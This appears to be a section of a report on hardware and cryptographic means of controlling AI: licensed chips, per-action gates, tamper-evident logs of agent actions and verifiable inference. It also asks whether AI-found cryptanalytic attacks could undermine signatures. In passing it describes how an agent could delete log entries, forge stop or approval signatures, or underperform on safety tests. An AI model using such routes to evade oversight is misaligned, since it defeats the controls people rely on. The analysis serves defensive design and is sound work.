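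The right licence length depends on how quickly the harm happens. For a training run that takes months, a week's delay in stopping it may be acceptable. An agent that is emptying a bank account could finish long before a one-hour licence ran out, and with licences that short, every brief network fault would shut the chips down. A gate that checks each payment is a better control for that agent.

### Licences through a firmware update

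The embedded off-switch needs new chips. An earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), proposed a version for existing chips that changes their *firmware*, the low-level software that runs on the device itself. The general idea, *offline licensing*, comes from even earlier work by Aarne, Kulp and others.

Each licence names one chip, has a number and allows a certain count of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10^15, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week. The firmware checks the regulator's signature and the chip's identity, and accepts the licence only if its number is higher than any the chip has used before. It then records the number, adds the cycles to a meter and lets the chip run until the meter reaches zero.

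Like the version check in Governable AI, this needs memory that nobody can reset. Chips have a little write-once memory of this kind, but Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds of bits may be free. If each licence uses up one bit and 100 bits are free, the licences have to last about 18 days each to cover five years. The amount of spare memory therefore limits how short the licences can be. If a chip lacks enough memory, Petrie proposes that it generate random data and request a new authorisation each time it starts.

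Owners could also save licences and use them to keep their chips running after the regulator stops issuing more. Petrie suggests that the regulator issue new licences only after it receives attested evidence that the owner has used the old ones.

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a sturdier version six, and deployment perhaps a year. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the H100 already checks that its firmware is genuine and refuses older versions. But the restriction depends entirely on that firmware, so one flawed release could let every chip that accepts it escape the licence check. Petrie and Aarne (2025) warn in *Part II* of a series on hardware guarantees that a physical attack can also make an unprotected device accept unauthorised firmware.

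Licence checks may be good enough for export controls even if a delicate attack on a chip can defeat them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends requiring chips to get periodic authorisation through firmware, and says the aim is to reduce the expected number of working smuggled chips, not to achieve perfect security. A smuggler with thousands of chips would have to repeat the attack on each one. The case for these checks is weaker if the concern is a single determined company or state.

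### A processor that checks what the chip is doing

An off-switch controls whether a chip may run, but not what it may run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes controlling both by sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, open-source processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip would pass through this *guarantee processor*, which could read them.

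The guarantee processor could require a licence only for some work, such as a training run above a certain size. An outage would then stop only the large jobs, which would make it much easier to choose how long a licence lasts. The processor could also keep a model's weights encrypted except on approved devices, or block training until the developer has run a required safety test.

To keep the rules current, Petrie and colleagues suggest that every device install a signed update at regular intervals, such as every three months, or stop working. This is also fail-closed, but three months is far too long for an emergency stop. They would let the authorities shorten the interval when necessary.

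The enclosure would contain the memory as well as the chip, which would obstruct physical attacks on memory such as TEE.fail and DDRop. If someone broke in, the enclosure would erase the device's keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. Petrie and Aarne explain that checking past behaviour needs only an enclosure that shows signs of tampering. Enforcing a rule about future behaviour needs one that disables the chip when breached, because otherwise a state could openly break the enclosure and keep using the chip.

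Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and on the rules they support. It is hard to build an enclosure that resists tampering by a state, lets the chip cool, and rarely destroys it by mistake. Checking compliance with the rules can also be hard. A processor may count operations accurately, but it is an open research question whether a safety test has measured what a model can do, especially if someone has trained the model to underperform.

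Petrie and Aarne aimed to have a system ready for large-scale use by 2027. The quickest hardware route would add the guarantee processor to existing machines, perhaps in place of the network card. Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one such version in less than two years (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). Building the processor into the chip would be safer but much slower.

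| Design | What it can enforce | How soon | Main unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | whether a chip runs | about a year, on existing chips | physical attacks and flawed firmware |
| Embedded off-switch | whether a chip runs | years, on new chips only | nobody has built it |
| Guarantee processor added to existing machines | what a chip runs | under two years to design and test one version | keeping it attached to the chip |
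| Guarantee processor built into new chips | what a chip runs | 3.7 to 7.9 years until older chips stop mattering at the frontier | an enclosure that resists a state |

People who favour the designs made these estimates in 2024 and 2025. Each estimate assumes that developers have already started, and most also assume that chipmakers help.

### Old chips and slow hardware

Millions of AI chips without a licence check are already in use, and a company or an AI system that had them could ignore the scheme. Petrie and Aarne reply that old chips become less important. Using figures from Epoch AI, a research institute, they estimate that a generation stops being useful for the most advanced training 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. Adding the licence check to all leading chips might take another one to four years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Work that began in December 2026 would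 take effect between the summer of 2030 and late 2034.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include offline licensing in their plan for a worldwide pause on large training runs, but concede that not all the hardware mechanisms are ready to deploy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate from the same group that chips able to count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years.

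The reply about displacement also depends on the amount of computing power continuing to grow quickly. Petrie and Aarne note that slower growth would keep old chips relevant for longer. The reply covers only frontier training, and a chip too old to train the newest model can often still run a model that someone else has trained. The weights may be easier to smuggle than the chips.

Firmware could close part of the gap, since manufacturers can update chips they have already sold, but the owners have to install the update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier access to future chips. This gives honest companies a good reason to comply, but not smugglers, who have no warranty.

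Starting with firmware seems sensible for a regulator that wants licensing within a few years. Petrie designed the licences so that the same files and approval process would work later with stronger hardware. The regulator could learn from the weaker firmware version how often outages happen and how long licences need to last.

### Tampering before delivery

The manufacturer, or someone who has infiltrated it, could leave out the security blocks or add a hidden way around them. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits.

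The sample size needed depends on how many altered chips would matter. If someone has altered 10,000 chips out of a million, the scale Petrie worries about, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, and 300 is a small number of chips to destroy. If only 1,000 are altered, the same sample would miss them all about three times out of four. Both figures assume that inspectors recognise an altered circuit among 80 billion transistors.

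Adding guarantee processors after manufacture also creates a risk that chips will disappear before they get one. Petrie and Aarne see avoiding this risk as an advantage of building the processor into the chip, since the same manufacturing step then produces both.

### When the switch is the target

NVIDIA objects to the whole idea. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that kill switches in chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake (Hürriyet Daily News, *Nvidia says its AI chips have no 'kill switches and backdoors'*). He also cited the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip of the 1990s whose built-in access for the authorities turned out to have exploitable flaws (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*).

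NVIDIA had a commercial reason to say this, because the Chinese authorities had just summoned it over suspicions that its H20 chips had such features, but the objection is still worth answering. A licensing scheme partly meets it because there is no shutdown command for a hacker to steal. Someone who breaks into the network can block renewals, but the chips keep running until their allowance runs out, which may give the authoriser days to restore service. Petrie and colleagues would also publish their design in full, so it would not be a secret backdoor.

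But Reber's objection also applies to openly installed switches, and it is stronger here. An attacker who keeps the licence servers offline for longer than a licence lasts stops every lawful chip that depends on them. Destroying every copy of the signing key would be worse, because chips with the public key wired in could never accept a new licence. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, but each extra copy could be stolen, and a thief with the key could license any chip without limit. Requiring several parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips, would reduce both the chance of a theft and the damage it could do.

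Sharma (2026), in *'Kill switch'*, treats remote shutdown as a threat to the sovereignty of countries that buy foreign chips. Publishing the design doesn't remove that threat, because a buyer who can read every detail of it still can't sign a licence.

Most buyers will see losing their computers to an attack or a dispute as a more immediate danger than the one the switch is meant to prevent. The case for licences is strongest for large clusters of the most advanced chips, where the possible harm is greatest and there are few owners, who can afford backup channels.

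### What exists in late 2026

The closest thing to a working example is much smaller than a data-centre chip. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a gate that requires approval for every job an accelerator performs. On ordinary systems, the processor starts a job by writing values into the accelerator's registers, such as where to find the data and where to put the result. The accelerator runs whatever job those values specify.

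In WADJET, a separate circuit board approves each job by encrypting and authenticating the job's full list of values together with a sequence number. A gate holds the job back until it has checked everything, and accepts only a sequence number higher than the last one it accepted. It then marks the approval as used and writes the values itself. In a software model, a gate that checked each value separately ran jobs that combined parts of two approved ones, while a gate that checked the whole job blocked them all.

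El-Hadedy tested the gate on a Zynq-7020, a small programmable chip, while the chip ran a language model. The gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones. The check added about ten microseconds per job. One pass of the model needs 210 jobs, so the check added about two milliseconds per pass.

This shows that single-use signed permission can have low enough overhead to be required thousands of times in normal operation. It provides little evidence about how the gate would hold up against a hostile owner, because El-Hadedy excludes physical attacks and assumes that untrusted software can't reset the gate and so clear its key and its memory of used approvals. The gate also shares a secret key with the approving board, a weakness that Petrie's public-key blocks avoid.

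The trend in commercial AI chips is towards tracking. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that in late November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require specialist cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can show where chips are but, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, cannot disable them. Sharma finds no widely documented case of a chipmaker admitting that it had remotely disabled chips over an export violation.

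US legislation is moving in the same direction. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December 2026 the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress has not yet passed. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and counts periodic visits by auditors as a "chip security mechanism". Under that wording, a chip could comply without any change to its hardware or firmware.

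The act would not stop a diverted chip from running, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who co-sponsors the act, originally wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up as well, and told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to do so.

A separate bipartisan proposal from July 2026 would allow shutdowns of models rather than chips. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a model that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. This is a conventional stop order, which works only if it reaches a company that obeys it.

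Foster has returned to the stricter idea and intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could certainly implement the tracking in the current act. NVIDIA has not confirmed giving this assurance, which does not cover licences.

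## Logs that reveal tampering

When something goes wrong, an operator, a court or a regulator needs to know what the AI system did. An ordinary log file is poor evidence because anyone with administrator rights on the machine, possibly including the agent, can delete a line without leaving a trace. A *tamper-evident log* uses hashes so that outsiders can detect such a change.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

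In a *hash chain*, the program that writes the log computes a hash for each entry from the entry's text and the previous hash:

*h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)*

Suppose agent 7's log has three entries:

1. 10:02, paid a supplier 400 dollars
2. 10:05, copied the customer database
3. 10:09, paid a supplier 90 dollars

Suppose an auditor saved a copy of h(3), the final value of the hash chain. If someone later deletes entry 2, the auditor will get a different final value when recomputing the chain, because h(3) depends on h(2). Editing an entry or swapping two of them also changes the final value. Measured boot uses a similar chain to extend its register.

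A chain is awkward when the auditor wants to check one old entry in a long log, because that means recomputing the hash of every entry after it. A *Merkle tree* is quicker. The program hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and keeps pairing the results until a single hash, the *root*, remains. In a log of eight entries, the owner can prove that entry 3 is present by handing over the entry and three hashes:

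1. The auditor hashes entry 3.
2. Hashing the result together with the hash of entry 4 gives the hash for entries 3 and 4.
3. Hashing that with the hash for entries 1 and 2 gives the hash for entries 1 to 4.
4. Hashing that with the hash for entries 5 to 8 gives the root, which the auditor compares with the root on file.

A log of 1,048,576 entries (2^20) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the log adds one more hash.

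*Right to History* (2026), which applies Merkle trees to logs of agents' actions, cites Certificate Transparency as a precedent. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that now protects billions of the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Such logs also offer *consistency proofs*, short lists of hashes that show that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

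### Who keeps the latest hash

These checks work only if the auditor has a hash that the log's owner can't change. Otherwise the owner can delete entry 500,000 of a million, recompute every later hash in about a second, and present a chain that looks intact. Signing the entries doesn't help if the owner also has the signing key. An agent that controls both the log and the key could hide a deletion in the same way.

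The owner therefore has to *anchor* the log by regularly giving its latest hash or root to outsiders. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) publishes this value on a blockchain, but a regulator could also just keep a copy.

Anchoring protects only entries that are already in the log. If the owner anchors on the hour, an entry from 10:05 can disappear without a trace until 11:00. The owner could also give two outsiders roots from two different logs, which they would discover only by comparing the roots. A root is 32 bytes long, so nobody can use it to restore a deleted entry. If the owner destroys the log, the regulator can tell that something is missing but not what it was, so someone outside should keep a full copy of any log that matters.

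### Entries that nobody wrote

A log has *integrity* if nobody has changed its entries since the program wrote them, and *completeness* if it records everything that happened. Hashes and signatures help only with integrity.

If an agent makes a payment and nothing records it, the log is identical to the log of a day without that payment, so no check on the log alone can distinguish the two days. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a version of this under an explicit model. To test whether the log is complete, an auditor therefore has to compare it with a second record that the agent doesn't write. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as a non-goal.

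Zhao describes an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. The agent, the server that issues approvals, and the mail gateway that every external email must pass through each keep their own log. For one email to a press address, the agent's log contained a confirmation from the agent's own chat window. The gateway had delivered the email, but the server had issued no approval for it.

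That one email disproves a claim that the agent followed the policy all month, as long as the server's log is complete. Supporting the claim takes far more work, because the auditor has to match every delivery to an approval. The auditor can do this only because all email leaving the firm passes through the gateway.

So a complete log needs an enforcement point on every path from the agent to an action. Each point should write the log entry before releasing the action, and block the action if it can't write the entry. Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel is designed to do this. It sits on the only path and leaves a signed record of every allowed action. Remote attestation can confirm that an enforcement point loaded the approved logging program, but not that the agent has no other path. If the agent in Zhao's example could upload the document to a website, the mail gateway's log would include every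 email but not the leak.

Log entries also need enough detail. Zhao notes that a draft internet standard for agent authorisation requires a log to include the action requested, but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A log that meets this minimum could show that the agent sent an email with permission, but not whether the email went to the lawyer or to the press.

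### Tool calls signed by the provider

In a September 2026 survey of four AI providers, Ansari found that two sign part of what their models produce. Anthropic signs blocks of its models' reasoning. Google signs reasoning on its cloud platform, Vertex AI, and for Gemini 3 it also signs tool calls. OpenAI checks that a tool call has the right structure, and Amazon's Bedrock service logs activity, but neither signs individual calls.

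An agent's software usually sends the model's earlier reasoning back with the next request, and the signatures let the provider check that nobody has altered it in between. Gemini 3 Pro rejects a request if a required signature is missing.

Outsiders gain little from these signatures, which Ansari classifies as integrity checks that the provider can authenticate, not as evidence of origin that a third party can verify. A court that found one in a company's log would have to ask Anthropic or Google whether it was genuine. Even a publicly verifiable signature would prove only that the model had requested a tool call. The tool might have failed, or the company's software might have made other calls that the model never requested.

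### Mandato

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) combines signed permission, a gate and an anchored log in one design. A person or company signs a *mandate*, which specifies which tools an agent may use, within what limits and until when. For example, a finance director might let an agent pay listed suppliers up to 500 dollars without asking, require a person's confirmation above that, and cap the monthly total. The agent can pass on part of its mandate to another agent but can't widen it.

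Every tool call goes through a proxy, which the agent treats as the tool itself. The proxy uses fixed rules, not a language model, to permit the call, refuse it or send it to a person. It then adds the decision to a hash chain, with a reference to the mandate it applied. Sensitive details such as account numbers can be recorded as hashes, so the company can reveal them later if it has to. The proxy regularly computes a Merkle root over recent entries and gets an outside timestamp for it.

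Racioppi maps the design onto two articles of the EU's AI Act. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events, and Article 14 requires effective human oversight, including the ability to interrupt the system. Racioppi relies on the proxy and the anchored log for Article 12, and on the mandate as evidence for Article 14, because the mandate identifies who decided that a kind of action could run without a person watching. According to Zhao, both requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I.

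This would be more useful to an investigator than most logs, but Racioppi goes too far in claiming that an auditor with the log, the timestamped roots and the public keys can verify completeness without trusting the operator. By Zhao's argument, those materials can establish only integrity. Completeness depends on the tools refusing every connection that doesn't come from the proxy, and the operator may be the one who configures them. An operator could also drop an entry before the next timestamp. Racioppi acknowledges this and suggests shorter intervals or a second signer.

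Racioppi reports no measurements, because the system is still under construction. The evaluation plan's targets are at most 5% extra delay for nearly all automatic decisions and a log that misses no calls, even when testers make parts of the system fail.

### Certificates that an action met a rule

An auditor reads a log after the agent has acted. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an agent attach a proof to each important action, so that a gate can confirm before the agent acts that the action meets a formal rule.

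The first step is to turn the rule into arithmetic, with 0 for true and any positive number for false. "Equals" becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication. Take the rule that a payment must go to supplier 17 or supplier 23 and must match the invoice. For recipient *r*, amount *a* and invoice value *v*, this becomes:

*(r − 17)² × (r − 23)² + (a − v)²*

Paying supplier 23 the 400 dollars on its invoice gives 0. Paying it 4,000 dollars gives 12,960,000, and paying supplier 20 the right amount gives 81.

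The gate could easily do this sum itself. A proof becomes worthwhile when the invoice is confidential or the calculation is enormous. The agent's side first commits to all its numbers, often with a Merkle root, so that it can't change them later. The proof system then turns the claim into one about a polynomial and tests it at a random point. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives the bound for one common kind of polynomial. If the polynomial isn't zero everywhere, the chance that it is zero at a random point is at most the number of variables divided by the number of values each can take. For 30 variables and 2^124 values, that is less than 1 in 10^35. The checker can therefore catch a false claim without repeating the calculation.

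The gate accepts the action only if the proof is valid for the approved rule. Gabbay states that such a proof doesn't show that the rule is right, or that the program translating it into arithmetic has no bugs. If the finance director forgot to limit the number of payments, the agent could empty the account with a valid certificate for each payment.

The input data can also be false. The certificate proves only that some hidden data satisfies the rule. An agent could satisfy the rule with an invented invoice for 400 dollars, so the rule should also require the supplier's signature on the invoice. Gabbay presents the scheme as a roadmap and has not yet benchmarked how much computation the proofs require.

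### The cost of proving what a model computed

There are recent measurements of such proofs for one very large calculation, the output of a language model. A proof of this kind shows that a model with particular weights produced a particular reply, even if the checker never sees the weights.

| System | Model | Proving time | Cost relative to running the model | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
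| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference | not given | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 41 to 50 times | 135 MiB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | about 110 tokens a second | 72 to 94 times | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds |

The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which offers a much faster alternative. The alternative commits to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals samples of it, but it relies on "separability" assumptions instead of cryptographic ones. Solberg built Sable. FlashProve is Anthropic's prototype from November 2026, and its figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Both new systems run on a single GPU. Their proving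 times are at or below the low end of the range that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives for published systems, about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token.

Sable and FlashProve both have serious limits. Each Sable proof leaks a little of the model, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal all the weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. Its proofs are also for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. FlashProve hides the weights. But according to Solberg, whose system competes with it, a FlashProve proof checks a single token by default, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes the check as if it were a complete, shorter reply. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* reports that Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its products.

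These proofs are too slow to wait for before each action. Solberg describes FlashProve as proving 24 windows of 1,024 tokens together at about 111 tokens a second, or nearly four minutes per batch. The proofs are more practical for spot checks on an anchored log. Suppose a provider serves 10,000 replies a day and anchors the log before a regulator picks 300 of them at random. If 1% of the replies came from the wrong model, the regulator would very probably pick at least one of those, as with the sample of 300 chips, and the provider could not produce a valid proof for it. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request, the 300 proofs would cost about 19 dollars. The check would not cover replies missing from the log.

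### From a log entry to a stop order

None of these logs can stop an agent. If agent 7 starts emptying an account at 10:05, the log records the first payment immediately, but the outside timestamp may not follow until 11:00, and a person may not read the entry until the afternoon. A monitoring program could read entries as they arrive and react within seconds, but it would still need a gate to block the next payment. It would also have to recognise the theft, which is hard if each payment looks ordinary.

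The operator can then use the log to find the mandate that allowed the payments and revoke it. In Mandato, the proxy then refuses further calls under that mandate. It also refuses calls if its list of revocations is too old, so cutting the connection doesn't keep the agent running. If the case is serious enough, a regulator can withhold the next licence for the chips. Shutting down a system that earns money is costly, and its owner may contest the decision, which is much easier to defend with a record the owner could not have rewritten. The log can also show whose key authorised the payments, but Zhao cautions that it can't show what that person understood or who is legally responsible.

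## Whether signatures stay unforgeable when AI can do cryptanalysis

Every mechanism described so far assumes that the AI can't forge a signature. An agent that can forge signatures could sign "resume agent 7" after its operator stopped it, write new rules for its own gate, approve its own payments or license any chip. The enforcement points would check these messages correctly and still accept them.

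Nobody has proved that *cryptanalysis*, the search for ways to break cryptographic schemes, must fail. The security proof by Goldwasser and colleagues assumes that factoring is hard. A proof that even one public-key signature scheme is secure would also settle P versus NP, the 55-year-old question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Signatures are easy to check, so if the answer were yes, they would be easy to forge. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports speculation that AI might soon settle the question. Even a "no" would not prove signatures secure, because it would show only that some cases of some problems are hard, and a signature scheme is secure only if nearly every randomly generated key is hard to attack.

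Confidence in signatures comes from decades of failed attacks. The strength of that evidence depends on who has tried and how hard. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, survived expert review until researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop.

### Two attacks from July 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers developed with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. The more important attack is on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review and was one of nine candidates left in NIST's search for additional signature standards.

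Mythos Preview found an attack that cut the estimated number of steps needed to recover a HAWK-256 private key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. An ordinary computer can carry out 2^38 steps, and Anthropic's researchers ran the attack from start to finish. Finding and checking it took about 60 hours and $100,000 of model use. The person supervising the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

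No deployed system uses HAWK. The Hacker News (2026) also points out that HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers published as a target for attackers. They proposed HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 for use, and both remain impractical to attack. But the attack roughly halves the effective length of a HAWK key, so the designers would have to double the key size to restore the intended security. The scheme would then lose much of the compactness that made it attractive.

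The second attack is on AES, the most widely used cipher. AES scrambles data by repeating the same operation, ten times for a 128-bit key, and cryptographers test its safety margin by attacking versions with fewer repetitions, or rounds. Mythos Preview made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The improved attack doesn't break the full ten rounds, and nobody could carry it out even on seven, because the attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt about 4 × 10^31 chosen messages.

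HAWK is the more worrying case for control hardware. A public-key signature scheme needs a problem with much more mathematical structure than a cipher needs, because that structure gives the key holder a shortcut. The same structure may also contain a shortcut for an attacker.

Less-studied ciphers may still be weak. Anthropic also reports an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The best earlier attack needed 2^98 pairs of messages, while the new one needs fewer than 2^30 messages and under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher remains unbroken. But engineers who have to fit a check into a tiny circuit will be tempted to use lightweight algorithms like LEA, which have had far less scrutiny than AES.

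A failed search by an AI model can also be misleading. At first Mythos Preview generated messages that nobody could improve the attacks on AES, and it made progress only after a researcher told it to keep looking for new ideas. It produced an attack after about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. A company that says its model found no weakness in a signature scheme should therefore say how long the model searched and how much the staff prompted it to keep looking.

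### The lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The papers contain results from unreleased Claude models. ML-DSA, NIST's main signature standard for replacing schemes such as ECDSA, relies on lattices with extra algebraic structure that makes them efficient.

One of the papers gives a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-DSA. For a fixed number of structured components, its running time grows as n^O(log n), where *n* is the size of each component. This is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected. The formula doesn't show whether the algorithm is practical at the size ML-DSA uses, *n* = 256, because the O hides a constant that multiplies the exponent. A constant of 1 would give 256^(log₂ 256), or 2^64, which sounds almost practical, but a constant of 16 would give 2^1024.

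The attack does seem to need around that many operations or more. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of independent cryptographers that formed that weekend, says in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break even the smallest version of ML-DSA. CIRG notes that ML-DSA reaches higher security levels by adding components while *n* stays at 256, so the improvement for large *n* doesn't carry over directly. It expects someone to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will matter at the sizes used in practice.

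Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people who already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because a hurried change is more likely to cause harm than the attack is. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) prints the full statement in which Anthropic says its results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers raised the company's confidence in unstructured lattices.

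These assessments are compatible, but they are more useful to a website operator, who can wait for NIST's advice and then install an update, than to a chip designer, who has to decide now which scheme will still be safe in ten years. CIRG mentions another reason for caution, a separate group of non-quantum attacks on structured lattices. These attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how long a standard logic problem takes to solve. They are only slightly faster than exponential, but they show that a long-standing assumption about hardness can turn out to be false.

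### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged owners and vendors of national security systems to move faster to *post-quantum* algorithms, which should withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the call to the lattice papers. But the NSA also wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, explained that these private discoveries were different from the published lattice results.

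Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed this on 5 December in their joint statement about the mathematical weaknesses each had found. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule.

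A chip designer therefore can't tell from the statement whether the affected algorithms include ECDSA, the scheme in Petrie's main design for an embedded off-switch. thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* reports that Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, an elliptic curve that many ECDSA systems use. The announcement doesn't establish that ECDSA is affected, since quantum computers were already a reason to leave P-256.

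Keeping the methods secret gives defenders time against outside attackers. It helps less if the attacker is the model that found the weakness, or another copy of it. The discoveries came from tests of unreleased models, the systems a signed stop order would most need to control. OpenAI and Anthropic say they are strengthening safeguards to keep their internal models from helping develop new attacks. If those safeguards consist of training and filters, the signed gate would depend on the kind of control it was supposed to replace.

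Halting the research would not remove this problem. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography work. The companies replied, quoting Goldwasser, that a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A slowdown would also give gate designers less warning.

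### When nobody can replace the key

Goldwasser argues that the foundations of cryptography are not crumbling, and that confidence in the field should come from its ability to withstand scrutiny and adapt to new discoveries. Unlike software, a circuit can't be adapted this way.

Petrie would wire the authoriser's public key into each security block so that nobody could change it. This is a good defence against tampering, but if someone learns to forge ECDSA signatures, every ECDSA block already sold will accept forged licences for the rest of its working life, and the authoriser can do nothing about it. The NSA has the same concern about ordinary equipment. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency's priorities include firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, because they may be impossible to update after purchase.

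The NSA recommends isolating and monitoring systems that owners can't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. That works for a server in a government building but not for a smuggled AI chip, because the authoriser doesn't know where the chip is.

Signatures have one advantage over encryption. Spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once someone breaks the cipher, but a licence forged in 2035 can't undo a chip's refusal in 2029, so the signature scheme only has to stay secure for as long as the chip is useful. Signed logs are an exception, because a later forger could invent old entries. Hashes that outsiders saved before the break would still expose the changes.

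An updatable scheme lets the authoriser replace a broken algorithm, but the chip must then be able to recognise a genuine update. If the authoriser signs updates with ECDSA and ECDSA is broken, an attacker can install their own key and lock the authoriser out. That would be worse than a break with a fixed key, where the chip would still accept the authoriser's licences as well as the attacker's. The authoriser therefore needs to sign updates with a different scheme, preferably a very conservative one, and that scheme has to be permanent.

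The NSA also wants new equipment to have spare memory and processing power for future algorithms. A security block with 40,000 transistors has almost no room for this, unlike a server.

### Larger signatures on 10,000 blocks

A typical ECDSA signature takes 64 bytes. A signature from ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of ML-DSA in NIST's FIPS 204 standard, takes 2,420 bytes. The table shows how much space each scheme's signatures would take on a chip with 10,000 separately signed blocks. SLH-DSA is NIST's hash-based signature standard. The last column assumes ordinary on-chip memory with six transistors per bit.

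| Scheme | One signature | 10,000 signatures | Transistors to store one signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | 64 bytes | 0.64 MB | 3,072 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 24.2 MB | 116,160 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | 46.3 MB | 222,096 |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | 7,856 bytes | 78.6 MB | 377,088 |

The traffic is manageable. A million chips renewing once a day with ML-DSA-44 would receive 24.2 terabytes a day, or about 2.2 gigabits a second. Petrie worries that the nonces leaving an isolated data centre could carry stolen data, but signatures travel inwards, so larger ones don't add to that risk.

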